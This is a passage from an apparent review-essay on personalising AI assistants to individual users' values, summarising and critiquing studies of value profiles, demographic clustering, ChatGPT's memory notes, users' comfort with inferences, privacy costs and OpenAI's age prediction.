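The cluster method gives a user no description of herself that she could check. A value profile does, provided that a short text can hold most of what matters in her record. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much it holds, using two language models:

1. The *encoder* reads some of a person's past ratings and writes a profile of the values that might explain them.
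2. The *decoder* reads the profile and a new item, then gives a probability for each rating she might choose.

The team kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder on half of the raters. They tested it on the other half, using ratings that the encoder hadn't seen. For comparison, they trained other decoders that received either a person's past ratings directly, her demographics, or no information about her.

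They then calculated how much each description improved the predictions. Let *H* be the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the decoder gave to the rating the person actually chose. The usable information in a description *D* is

*I*(*D*) = *H*(no description) − *H*(*D*).

Suppose a decoder with no description gives her actual rating a probability of 0.5. If a profile raises this to 0.7, the gain on that item is log(0.7/0.5), or about 0.34. If a misleading profile lowers it to 0.3, the loss is about 0.51. Accuracy doesn't reflect changes that leave the best single guess the same. For example, it would not improve if a profile cut the chance of "keep him at home" from 90% to 60% for a woman who disagreed, even though that profile would be informative about her.

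The clearest results come from four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot conversations and moral judgments. In all four, a person's past ratings were the most informative description of her. Profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest encoder the team had at the time, kept more than 70% of the information in those ratings. Weaker encoders did worse, and their profiles gave no significant gain on the chatbot conversations.

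Demographics generally added little, though the best predictions usually came from giving the decoder both a profile and demographics. The exception was OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, where demographics were more informative than the profiles. But the demographic details there included political affiliation. Someone who calls herself a conservative has already revealed something about her values, unlike someone who gives only her age or region.

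Sorensen and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a profile affects predictions in a sensible way. For each item, they took the two profiles that produced the most different predictions and asked Gemini to match each profile to its prediction. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For example, the likely judgment of choosing not to be vaccinated was "immoral" with a profile that put the collective good first and "moral" with one that stressed individual liberty.

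This comes close to testing whether people with different values get different answers, and the system did well. The test was easy, though, because the team chose the most divergent pairs and had another language model judge the results. A harder test would use two profiles that differ in one sentence, such as whether a father's wishes or a child's duty comes first.

A profile can also predict a person's ratings well but be wrong about the values behind them. Sorensen and colleagues call profiles guesses, because several values could explain the same ratings, and they suggest that people might edit their profiles or write their own. If the encoder wrote that the woman "values family loyalty", she could replace this with what she actually thinks. The researchers didn't ask any raters whether their profiles described them, so nobody knows how often raters would want to change them.

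### When a few types are enough

If most people fell into a few types, a system could learn a user's type and lose little accuracy by treating her as typical of it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by replacing each person's profile with one from a small shared set. They began with 100 candidate profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that together predicted everyone's ratings best. They then assigned each new rater the one that best fit her past ratings.

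On two datasets, OpinionQA and DICES, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers about as well as a separate profile for each person. In OpinionQA, the clusters closely followed political ideology, although the method had no access to it. In DICES, 160 people judged whether chatbot conversations were offensive. Two clusters preserved 60% of the usable information there, roughly separating people who tolerate offensive language from people who don't. When the team used four clusters instead, demographic groups were spread almost evenly across them, so a rater's age or country would have been a poor predictor of her cluster.

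Eight clusters were clearly worse than individual profiles on the other two datasets, a hate speech dataset and ValuePrism. ValuePrism is weak evidence about how people vary, because each of its "raters" is a value, right or duty, not a person. That leaves three large datasets about people, and a few clusters were enough in two of them.

This is a point in favour of classes, since a developer who only wants to predict reactions to rude language may not need anything finer. But the method gives the clusters some advantage, because it assigns each person the shared profile that best predicts her past ratings and doesn't check the encoder's individual profiles this way before using them. A tie between the two may therefore mean that the individual profiles were poor. People's past ratings were still more informative than either kind of profile.

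The result also depends on how narrow the task is. All 990 DICES conversations raise much the same question, so one dimension explains much of the disagreement. The woman's tolerance for swearing wouldn't help anyone advise her about her father. A general assistant would need a separate set of types for each subject, or a very large number of types.

### Does distance from the group's centre show responsiveness?

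A system can score well on both accuracy and usable information by treating people as typical of their group, if they usually are. Zhong and colleagues' stereotyping measure is meant to detect this. It counts how often a model's answers lie closer to the group's middle than the respondent's own answers do. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 80.8% with profiles to 32.4% with conversations. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to conversation giving the model individual evidence that outweighs the stereotype.

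The conversations contained almost no such evidence. A language model simulated the users from their demographic profiles, without being given their survey answers, and made up any other personal details. In the published example, a 57-year-old clerk in Serbia asks whether a certificate in Excel, bookkeeping or project administration would raise his pay fastest. The model being tested then has to answer 55 questions on subjects such as religion and politics.

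A further test shortened the career conversations. GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's middle for 85.1% of respondents after one exchange, 80.5% after three, and 23.6% after all five. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop to the build-up of individual detail. Since that detail was invented, it could have brought the answers closer to a real respondent's values only by chance. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.1's correlation with users was lower after conversations than with no information.

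One published case shows how arbitrary such changes can be. Llama-3.1-8B had to predict the Serbian clerk's confidence in elections on a scale from 1 ("a great deal") to 4 ("none at all"). It chose 3 when it saw his profile and 1 after each conversation. After the conversation about investments, it explained its choice of 1 by saying that he had no confidence at all.

The measure has a more basic problem, because a prediction can be far from the group's middle without being close to the person's own answer. Suppose the group's middle is 6 on a scale from 1 to 10 and the respondent answers 8. A prediction of 7 counts as stereotyping because it is closer to the middle than her answer is, while a prediction of 3 doesn't, although it is much further from what she said. Random answers would often score well, and Llama-3.1-8B, the model least influenced by the profiles, had the lowest stereotyping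 rate, at 28.0%. The human baseline of about 50% doesn't indicate responsiveness either, since it comes from substituting a different member of the same group.

A good predictor may even score badly. Suppose a system uses a person's own record and explains 20% of the variation within her group, which would be a respectable result. If its predictions are cautious, they will spread only about 45% (the square root of 0.2) as far from the middle as people's real answers do. Over 55 questions, the system would therefore be closer to the middle than almost every respondent, although it used individual evidence throughout.

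This gives another reading of an experiment in which Zhong and colleagues added statements drawn from respondents' own survey answers to the demographic profile. The share of respondents for whom GPT-5.1 was closer to the middle rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They suggest that the statements worked as demographic fingerprints, adding to the stereotype, but better information could also have produced the rise by making the predictions more accurate and less erratic. They describe the test as preliminary and don't report how well its predictions correlated with respondents' answers, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

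Their stronger evidence concerns the demographic profiles. They shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and found that five of the seven models were closer to respondents' actual groups than chance would explain. But following the labels doesn't always improve accuracy. Giving Qwen2.5-7B a profile lowered its correlation with users from 0.599 to 0.550, even though its answers were closer to the middle for 69.4% of them.

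Researchers could test whether a model responds to an individual by checking whether its predictions differ from the group's average in the same direction as her answers do. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* reports a similar test in Europe that first removed differences between countries. The remaining correlation was 0.027, which suggests that the model captured very little about individuals beyond their country.

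### Where labels are reliable

In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) take a more hopeful view of demographic labels. They accept that a country is too broad a category and instead describe people by eleven attributes, including religion, income, occupation and parenthood. They then train a model only on cases where everyone with a given combination of attributes gave the same answer to a question, to teach it only the reliable links between background and values.

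In one example, models predict whether a well-educated Chinese woman with no religion would say that making her parents proud is one of her main goals. An untrained model predicted that someone like her would reject family expectations. The trained model correctly predicted that she would want to make her parents proud, because it had learned that in China these attributes don't imply indifference to one's parents.

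The overall gains are modest. A trained model with 8 billion parameters was right 48.6% of the time on new combinations of attributes, about the same as GPT-4o's 48.5%. A smaller model improved from 44.3% to 47.9%. Some of what the models learned carried over to eight countries absent from the training data, where average gains ranged from 2.8 to 16.2 points depending on the model's size. This is reasonable evidence that the links between attributes and values aren't entirely specific to each country.

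The data show less consensus than the method's full name, High-Consensus Demographic-Value Mapping, suggests. Only 32.8% of the samples shared their combination of attributes with anyone else. The rest were groups of one, in which disagreement was impossible. The filter removed about 9.2% of samples. If that is a share of all samples, as seems likely, then about 28% of the samples that could have shown disagreement did so. The people in the test came from the same filtered data, which makes labels look more reliable than they would be for the general public.

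Zhu and colleagues also found that accuracy fell sharply as people disagreed more about a question (a correlation of −0.857). Labels therefore work best on questions where nearly everyone agrees, which a system could answer almost as well without them. This suggests that an assistant should use labels for uncontroversial background and not for questions that divide a user's community. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their categories capture "Sociological Roles" and not "Psychological Individuals" with their own experiences.

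### Restoring known answers and predicting withheld ones

Some reports of high accuracy come from an easier task. In *ExpertIVS*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) built profiles of 480 respondents to the World Values Survey, 40 from each of 12 countries. Fourteen copies of a language model, each told to act as a different kind of social scientist, summarised one part of a respondent's answers. Another model then used the combined summary to play the respondent.

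When this model filled in the survey again, its answers matched the respondent's 90.8% of the time. The profile already summarised those answers, so this test measures how much information the summary preserved. To measure prediction, Wang and colleagues removed everything about one subject from the profile and had the model answer the questions on that subject using the rest. Accuracy fell to 57.4%.

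| Subject | Answers summarised in the profile | Subject withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 98.1% | 68.0% |
| Ethical values and norms | 91.4% | 67.3% |
| Migration | 97.4% | 47.5% |
| Corruption | 98.9% | 47.3% |
| Economic values | 78.5% | 46.3% |
| All 13 subjects | 90.8% | 57.4% |

Both columns use lenient scoring. The model only had to choose the right side on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and land in roughly the same third on a ten-point scale. Even so, it lost about a fifth of people's economic answers in the summary.

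The structured profiles beat plain lists of statements in the style of IndieValueCatalog, which scored 52.1% on withheld subjects. The advantage was 13.7 points in Britain, 11.1 in the United States and almost nothing in Egypt. But the published comparisons don't include the simplest baseline, predicting the most common answer for everyone. That method beat GPT-4o in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, so it isn't clear how much the profiles reveal about individuals.

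An assistant needs to restore answers a person has already given and predict ones she hasn't. It restores an answer when it remembers in October that the woman said in March that her father's wishes come first, which matters because people resent having to repeat themselves. The assistant has to predict when she has talked about her job, her faith and her politics but never about her parents. Assistants seem fairly good at restoring answers but are poor at predicting them.

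Removing demographics from the profiles lowered accuracy from 90.8% to 90.5% when the profile already contained the answers, and from 57.4% to 54.8% when it didn't cover the subject. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that demographics added little once GPT-4o had a person's statements. Group labels are therefore mainly useful as a fallback when a person hasn't spoken on the subject.

Wang and colleagues also tried the reverse, having a model guess people's demographics from their values alone. Its average accuracy ranged from 39.5% in Kenya to 59.2% in Britain. Country was often easy to guess, but age and education were not, and in India the model got education right only 7.5% of the time. A description of someone's values may reveal where she lives, but it leaves much of her demographic profile unclear. This is some evidence against the idea that value statements work mainly by revealing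 demographics.

### What held-out prediction cannot show

All these experiments use answers that people had already given, so they can't show whether a system accepts correction from someone it got wrong. Researchers could get closer by adding a statement to someone's record that conflicts with what her cluster suggests, then checking whether only the relevant predictions change. Zhu and colleagues switched respondents' income label between high and low, and found that their trained models changed fewer answers about subjects such as religion and trust than untrained ones did. That is a sign of stability, but it isn't a full label swap, because the models had no evidence of the respondents' own values to rely on instead.

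An average score also doesn't show which answers a system gets wrong. In IndieValueCatalog, people departed from the most common answer in their own cluster 26.3% of the time on coarse questions. The cluster method always predicts the most common answer, so it gets all of these wrong and is about 74% accurate overall. A second system that was right about 85% of the typical answers and 43% of the unusual ones would have about the same overall accuracy, but it would sometimes correctly predict where a person differs from the people most like her. Reporting accuracy on the unusual answers separately would show this difference.

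Averages can also hide differences between groups. In Jiang and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-70B and one version of GPT-4o both scored 63.7%, but GPT-4o's accuracy varied about 50% more across demographic groups than Llama's did.

The highest achievable accuracy is also unclear. The datasets based on the World Values Survey contain only one answer per person to each question, so they don't show how often people would repeat their answers. The trained model's 74.7% accuracy would be close to the limit if people gave the same coarse answer 80% of the time when asked again, but well below it if they did so 95% of the time.

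Finally, a correct prediction doesn't determine how an assistant should use it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that applying even a good model of someone's values to a system's behaviour is difficult. A system might correctly predict that the woman agrees children should look after their ill parents and still give her advice that ignores what matters most to her.

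## User studies and audits of deployed assistants

People mostly ask assistants for help with things like cover letters, recipes and homework. An assistant has to work out what they care about from these requests, whereas survey researchers can ask people about their values directly. Several recent studies have examined how well assistants infer users' values in real conversations and what users think of it.

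### What people ask for

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' answers to an open question about how an AI model should always behave. The answers averaged 40 words. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than about 23%. About 12% of participants asked for customisation, and about 1% rejected it.

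The 12% figure is rough because it combines people who wanted a model to adapt to them with people who wanted it to behave differently at work and in storytelling, a contrast the question suggested. The two people who coded the answers also disagreed about what counted as customisation. But someone who didn't mention customisation in 40 words may still want it. The few who objected to it were clear, and one wrote that a model shouldn't "change its behavior based on its interactions with me".

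People differed in what they meant by truthfulness. Some wanted claims that experts agree on, some wanted every side set out so that they could decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular facts. A system that recorded "values truthfulness" for all of them would put people who want different answers into one class. A value profile can therefore fail the same-class check even when it records what a person said, because a short label leaves out what the person meant.

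About 18% of respondents also said that AI shouldn't push a position or be biased, and some asked it to "leave the decision to the human". Respondents disagreed about human-like behaviour, which 57% of those who mentioned it wanted and 33% didn't.

Labels predicted some of these differences. Men were about 12 percentage points less likely than others to ask for helpfulness and friendliness, and people from Nordic countries were about 19 points more likely to ask for customisation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe these results as exploratory because they had no hypotheses beforehand and tested many combinations.

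The researchers also checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots. Twelve contained factual claims, and nine of those included at least one error. In two cases the user picked the answer with the most mistakes, presumably without noticing them. A system that learned from those choices would become less accurate, even though many participants asked for accuracy.

The survey doesn't show what people value in their own lives, because its questions were only about the behaviour of AI. For example, only one of the 1,500 respondents mentioned honouring elders, but we can't infer from this how the others would treat a father who needed care.

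### What ChatGPT remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT's memory, a set of short notes about a user that it can draw on in later conversations. The researchers recruited 80 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The users requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them to the researchers. They could do this because the GDPR, the European data protection law, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Saving a note leaves a trace in the exported data, so the researchers could find each note and the message that prompted it. They found 2,050 notes, belonging to 65 of the 80 users.

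Dash and colleagues searched the messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of the notes. They conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. That figure is probably too high, since the search would miss requests worded differently. The phrases they list are all English, and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the figure would have to be far too high to change the conclusion that ChatGPT saves most notes without being asked. OpenAI's documentation allows this, and users can review, change and delete what it has saved.

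GPT-4o labelled the notes for the researchers. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of them and especially sensitive data, such as information about health, in 7%. About a third of users had a note about health. These labels are approximate, because GPT-4o agreed with human annotators on the two legal categories 74% of the time. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks.

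GPT-4o also found information about the user's state of mind in 52% of the notes. Of these, 73% recorded a desire (which included preferences and goals) and 11% recorded a belief (which included values). So roughly 38% of all notes recorded something the user wanted, and at most 6% recorded a value. For example, the notes about a woman who had asked about night nurses and care homes might mention both, but not the reason she asked about both.

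Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of a note's words that appear somewhere in the user's full history, including earlier notes. A long history will contain most ordinary words whether or not it supports the note. When the team compared each note only with the message that prompted it, the overlap was 47%.

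GPT-4o's ratings of whether each note followed from the history are a better measure. It rated 77% of the notes as stated by users directly or in different words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 50 and mostly agreed. Some of the poorly rated notes may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. Others went a little beyond the evidence. For example, a request for bands like Nirvana produced the note "User likes Nirvana". Because the history included earlier notes, a mistaken note could also count as support for a later one.

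This is fairly good evidence that ChatGPT's notes reflect what people type. It is harder to say whether the notes are a good guide to a person. The note "The user is considering a care home for her father" would receive the top score, but it doesn't indicate how she will decide. The audit also didn't examine how the notes affected later answers, so it can't show whether ChatGPT responds to what it has saved.

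### From a conversation to a personalised answer

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, followed the process further. They took 550 conversations from 50 users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and divided personalisation into three stages:

1. Infer lasting facts about the user from her conversations.
2. Choose which of those facts matter for a new question.
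3. Use the chosen facts to write an answer.

Three annotators hired through Prolific judged the results of each stage.

For the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B listed facts about each user, such as "user is a Java developer". Zhang and colleagues compared the results with those from three datasets of artificial users and conversations. Annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the facts when the conversations were real. Developers who test their systems only on invented users will therefore overestimate how well those systems work. An invented user's conversations usually match a profile, but real users also paste in job advertisements and ask questions on behalf of friends.

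GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 facts that annotators had doubted or rejected. The most common fault, at 53.9%, was over-generalisation, such as concluding from one request for a translation that someone is learning French. Another 20.3% lacked evidence in the conversation. In 16.1%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for information about the user. For example, it inferred from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years' experience in marketing. Similarly, if the woman had once helped a neighbour write a letter about keeping his mother at home, an assistant might record the neighbour's convictions as her own.

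As a fairly simple remedy, the team trained a small model on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful facts, then sent these back to Llama for revision. In a test with 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. In a separate test, the small model caught about 93% of the problems, though about four in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Some of the improvement may come from making claims weaker. For example, "once asked for a French translation" is less likely to be wrong than "is learning French", but also less useful to an assistant.

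In the second stage, annotators and models selected which facts should influence the answer to a particular question. The annotators selected a fact about 20% of the time and the models 40% to 60% of the time. For example, Qwen3-4B initially selected a user's being "a creative individual" as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music, but no longer did so after training on the human judgments. Across the test set, the share of its selections that the annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61% after training.

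In the care-home question, an assistant that tends to use too much personal information might treat the woman's religion, job and taste in films as reasons to change its advice. Each irrelevant fact makes a stereotype more likely to influence the answer, and the assistant gives proportionally less attention to the one sentence about her father's wishes.

In the third stage, five models wrote answers using only the facts that most annotators had considered relevant. The annotators compared each answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. They rated the personalised answer equal to or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. The average rating was 3.18, so personalisation helped slightly overall. It slightly improved the answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

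Language models rated the same answers higher than people did, with averages from 3.4 to 4.0. Several open models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", whereas people rated answers about the same with or without such mentions. Training an assistant on these models' ratings could produce one that repeatedly mentions the woman's father without changing its advice.

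### Strangers as judges

The annotators had to guess what users wanted, because WildChat identifies people only by a coded internet address and nobody could ask them. One "user" may also be several people sharing a connection. For the last two stages, Zhang and colleagues paired users with 41 questions from another dataset, so annotators had to imagine what users would want from answers to questions those users had never asked.

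This affects each stage differently. In the first, an annotator can judge whether a conversation supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The person who wanted a French translation may really be learning French. In the second, an annotator might think the job abroad that the woman gave up is irrelevant to a question about care homes, while she might think it explains everything. The third stage depends most on the user, because whether an answer suits her is largely up to her.

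The annotators also disagreed with one another. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.31 for the facts, 0.43 for relevance and 0.31 for the finished answers. Zhang and colleagues trained several models to predict an answer's average rating, but the correlation with people's ratings reached only about 0.3. The annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so the models may have struggled partly because there was no shared standard to learn.

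Zhang and colleagues accept that the user should ideally be the judge of a personalised answer. Their results are good evidence that models claim too much about people and use too many of those claims, but much weaker evidence that users don't benefit from personalisation. A person who saw an answer based on her own life might like it more than a stranger would, or find its mistakes more annoying.

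### People's reactions to inferences about themselves

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) asked 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to rate inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The users uploaded their histories to a research tool, which made the inferences and showed the messages behind each one. Each user rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Users picked half of their inferences themselves, and the tool picked the other half as the most sensitive of the remainder.

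Participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, they rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. The sample probably understates people's discomfort, since people who dread this kind of analysis are unlikely to volunteer and most participants knew a lot about AI. The 77% isn't a general accuracy rate for such systems, because half the inferences were ones that had stood out to the participant.

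People disliked inferences most when they were both intrusive and surprising. The 23 inferences rated high on both had an average comfort rating of 1.7, compared with 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but unsurprising. A participant may be uneasy when an assistant infers that she is ill, and more uneasy if she can't tell what the inference was based on.

Some discomfort came from errors like those in WildChat. One participant pasted in a job description, and the tool treated details from it as facts about the participant. Another complained that if she mentioned something once, the system would hold on to it "as, like, a large core memory". The hired annotators had identified the same fault, so they and the users seem to agree on this point at least.

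Other inferences were correct but unwelcome. Of the 166 that participants rated as accurate, they did not consider 23 useful for the system to know. One participant who used ChatGPT mainly for work didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions. A hired annotator could hardly have predicted this objection from the conversation. An accurate inference can therefore be unacceptable to the user, even if it would improve the advice.

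The participants wanted more than a switch to turn memory off. They wanted to correct wrong inferences or have them withdrawn, and to limit who could use accurate ones that they considered private. Some also wanted inferences from a single task to expire. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing people each new inference with its evidence, so that they can accept or reject it before it affects an answer. This would help with the correction check, because the woman could see "believes that parents should live with their children", notice that it came from her neighbour's letter, and delete it. However, she would have to review a great many claims, and the researchers leave open how to balance her effort against her control.

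Comfort also depended on who would use an inference and what it was about, as these average ratings out of 5 show.

| Who would use the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools that act for the user | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

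People were least willing to share inferences about their relationships, which an assistant would need to advise a daughter about her father. Eighteen people are too few to establish how common this reluctance is, and nobody asked them about a case where they wanted such advice. The daughter might gladly tell an assistant about her father to get an answer to one question, but not want it to keep the information.

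The participants also rated the inferences without seeing any answers based on them, so when they called an inference useful, they were guessing how an assistant would use it. We know how a few people felt about being described, but not whether advice based on those descriptions would suit them.

### Privacy costs

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish a memory, which records something a user said, from an inference, which goes beyond it. For example, when a user asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a model can infer her position at work, her relationship with her manager and something about her health, though she has stated none of these. The inferences rely on what is usually true of people who write such emails, so a record that looks personal includes generalizations about a group.

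These inferences are also difficult to prevent. Removing names and addresses from a message doesn't help much, since the rest still supports the inference. Monteiro and colleagues cite research showing that people struggle to anticipate what a model can infer from their writing, and that small disclosures add up over many conversations. Some of their participants worried that a company could use this knowledge against them, for example by designing advertisements around a health problem. OpenAI has already introduced advertisements based on the content of conversations.

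More extensive memory would increase the exposure. Dash and colleagues trained models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and applied them to every message that might contain personal information, including those for which ChatGPT had saved no note. The share of notes with sensitive content rose from 28% to 32–35%, and there would be many more notes. In the woman's case, some of this information would be about her father, who may never have used an assistant.

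The same team built a tool that rewrites a question before the user sends it. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 questions, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewritten questions as revealing less about the user. ChatGPT also answered the unaltered questions again without any earlier context. Those answers and its answers to the rewritten questions were about equally similar to its original answers.

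Rewriting the question works well if the user wants general information, but it would serve the woman badly. Her question would become "What should people consider when choosing a care home?", which leaves out her father's wishes, the only evidence of what she values. The test may have missed this loss because it compared answers by overall similarity of meaning. By that measure, "Keep him at home if he wants to stay" and "Keep him at home because it is your duty" would be much alike.

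An assistant can, however, respond to someone without building a lasting profile of her. If it asks her what matters and uses her answer only in that conversation, it gets the most useful evidence with little loss of privacy. A profile is justified only if it saves her from repeating herself or supplies something relevant that she wouldn't have thought to mention.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI also openly classifies ChatGPT users by one trait, age. Since January 2026, it has used a model to estimate whether an account on its consumer plans belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as how long the account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics that people talk about.

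If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting or ideals of beauty. It carries no advertisements. The account stays active, and OpenAI notifies users it moves from the adult version. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

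An adult whom the model has misclassified can't correct the mistake just by saying so. The settings page shows her age category but doesn't let her edit her date of birth. She has to verify her age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or, in some cases in Italy, both. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only her date of birth or an estimate of her age. Once she has verified her age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Not every account can use this process, but according to the help page, an adult can use it at any time if an updated prediction has changed her age category.

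Judged by the three checks, this system deliberately treats people by class. Two adults whom the model takes for teenagers get the same restrictions, whatever they value. A user's own word doesn't override the prediction, because a fifteen-year-old who wants the adult version has a motive to lie about her age. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI said that it puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. A user who wants advice has no comparable motive to misstate her values.

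OpenAI's help page says that its age prediction "is not perfect", but neither the page nor the January announcement gives an error rate. TechRadar's *Il rilevamento dell'età di ChatGPT fa cilecca* reported that several adult subscribers had ended up in the version for teenagers, and that some objected to supplying more personal data to prove the system wrong. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

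OpenAI would need to publish both the share of adults it misclassifies and the share of teenagers it misses. A low error rate can still affect many people. For example, if 10% of accounts belong to teenagers, and the model identifies 90% of them while misclassifying 5% of adults, then out of 1,000 accounts it would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults. A third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults. OpenAI applies the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age, which protects more teenagers but restricts more adults. Successful appeals would undercount the misclassified adults, since some won't notice the restrictions or won't want to send a selfie.

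ChatGPT can correctly classify a user as a teenager and still miss what that particular teenager says. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, in which testers posed as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent. ChatGPT classified them as teenagers, but they talked about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder, in some cases for an hour, without setting off an alert to the parent.

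### Testing for adaptation to an implied identity

People reveal their age, region and background in many ways, and an assistant may adapt to these cues without saying so. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants thought that a change in how a system talks to you is "when it gets creepy", and minded visible recommendations less. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They found that language models make covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect, though models might behave differently when advising a speaker than when making decisions about one.

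An audit could apply the label swap. The auditor would send the care-home question from new accounts, always with the same statement that the father's wishes come first, and vary only the dialect, name or city. Since an assistant's answers vary by chance, one pair of replies would be weak evidence. If the assistant recommended home care in 50% of replies to one version and 65% to the other, the auditor would need about 170 replies to each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The auditor would also have to read the assistant's reasons, because replies may differ for legitimate reasons, such as the services available in each city.

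New accounts have no history, so this audit would miss whatever an assistant has inferred over months of use. Studying those inferences requires real users who can judge answers to their own questions. Monteiro and colleagues had suitable judges but showed them no advice, while Zhang and colleagues had strangers judge the advice. A study could combine the two approaches by asking people who have donated their histories to compare three answers to a question they really face, without telling them which is which. One answer would use notes about the participant, one would use no notes, and one would use notes about somebody similar in age and country. If participants preferred the first answer to the second, that would show that personalisation helped. If they also preferred it to the third, that would show that the help came from information about them as individuals and not just about people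 like them. Participants could then correct one of the notes and see whether the advice changed.

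## Whether serving group interests is an adequate substitute

If people in such a study liked the answer based on somebody similar as much as the one based on their own notes, an assistant could do without most of what it stores about them. It could learn what serves people of a given age, region or situation and apply that to everyone in the group. This idea is more promising than the poor record of demographic labels suggests, because people's interests can be more alike than their values. Carers disagree about what children owe their parents, but nearly all of them need sleep and would gain from knowing which benefits they can claim. An assistant can therefore help by mentioning respite care to every carer, without knowing what any of them believes.

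### The case for groups

The most practical argument for serving group interests is that evidence about individuals is scarce. A survey of 400 people can estimate the share of a community that favours care at home to within about five percentage points. Nobody could estimate one woman's values that well from half a dozen conversations. Eldagla and colleagues found that their method's predictions for new users got worse when it learned personal weights from five comparisons per user.

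Groups lose this advantage as they become narrower. Dividing the 400 respondents by two sexes, four age bands and five religions leaves an average of ten people in each group and a margin of error of about 30 points. Wu and Bodhwani suggest pooling data to make the estimates for small groups more stable. They also suggest checking the model on questions that groups answer alike, because any difference between groups in its answers would be stereotyping.

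Group estimates also reveal less about each person. An assistant that knows only what carers in a district tend to want has no record of the woman's searches or her father's health. But group data can harm people too. *What Can Fitness Apps Teach Us About Group Privacy?* (Metzger, Suh and colleagues, 2021) describes how Strava exposed sensitive military information while protecting individual users' data. *A Theory of Group Privacy* argues that targeting people through their groups can impair their autonomy even if they stay anonymous.

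A good group estimate also applies to members who never gave anyone their data. Eleven of the 13 experts on the panel for *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) agreed that the usual idea of disclosure covers only people in the dataset. In their view, penalising accurate predictions about anyone else requires a broader ethical framework.

Some goods are shared. An assistant can't speak a small language well unless developers collect text from many of its speakers, and then all of them benefit. A care home has one set of visiting hours, and a street is either open to cars or closed. Knowing what each resident values doesn't settle such questions, because somebody still has to combine those values into one decision.

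Other decisions could differ between users but should be the same for everyone. If each user's assistant behaved differently, regulators would find it hard to audit any of them, and users wouldn't know what to expect. An assistant also shouldn't misstate a drug's side effects, even to someone who would prefer a false account.

### The case for personalised preferences

Cristina Gârbacea accepts this last point in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. She would let an assistant adapt freely in matters that mainly affect the user, such as tone, format and technical level. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and the protection of third parties would stay the same whatever a user preferred. The assistant could adapt on value-laden and sensitive topics if users can see and contest what it has inferred. The care-home question doesn't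 fit neatly into this scheme because the woman's values should shape the advice, but the decision affects her father most.

Within those limits, Gârbacea opposes training on aggregated preferences. She begins with Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on a third, and the Borda result shows that shared reward models violate this condition. She concedes that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward models, and concludes from it only that every way of combining preferences involves a value judgment.

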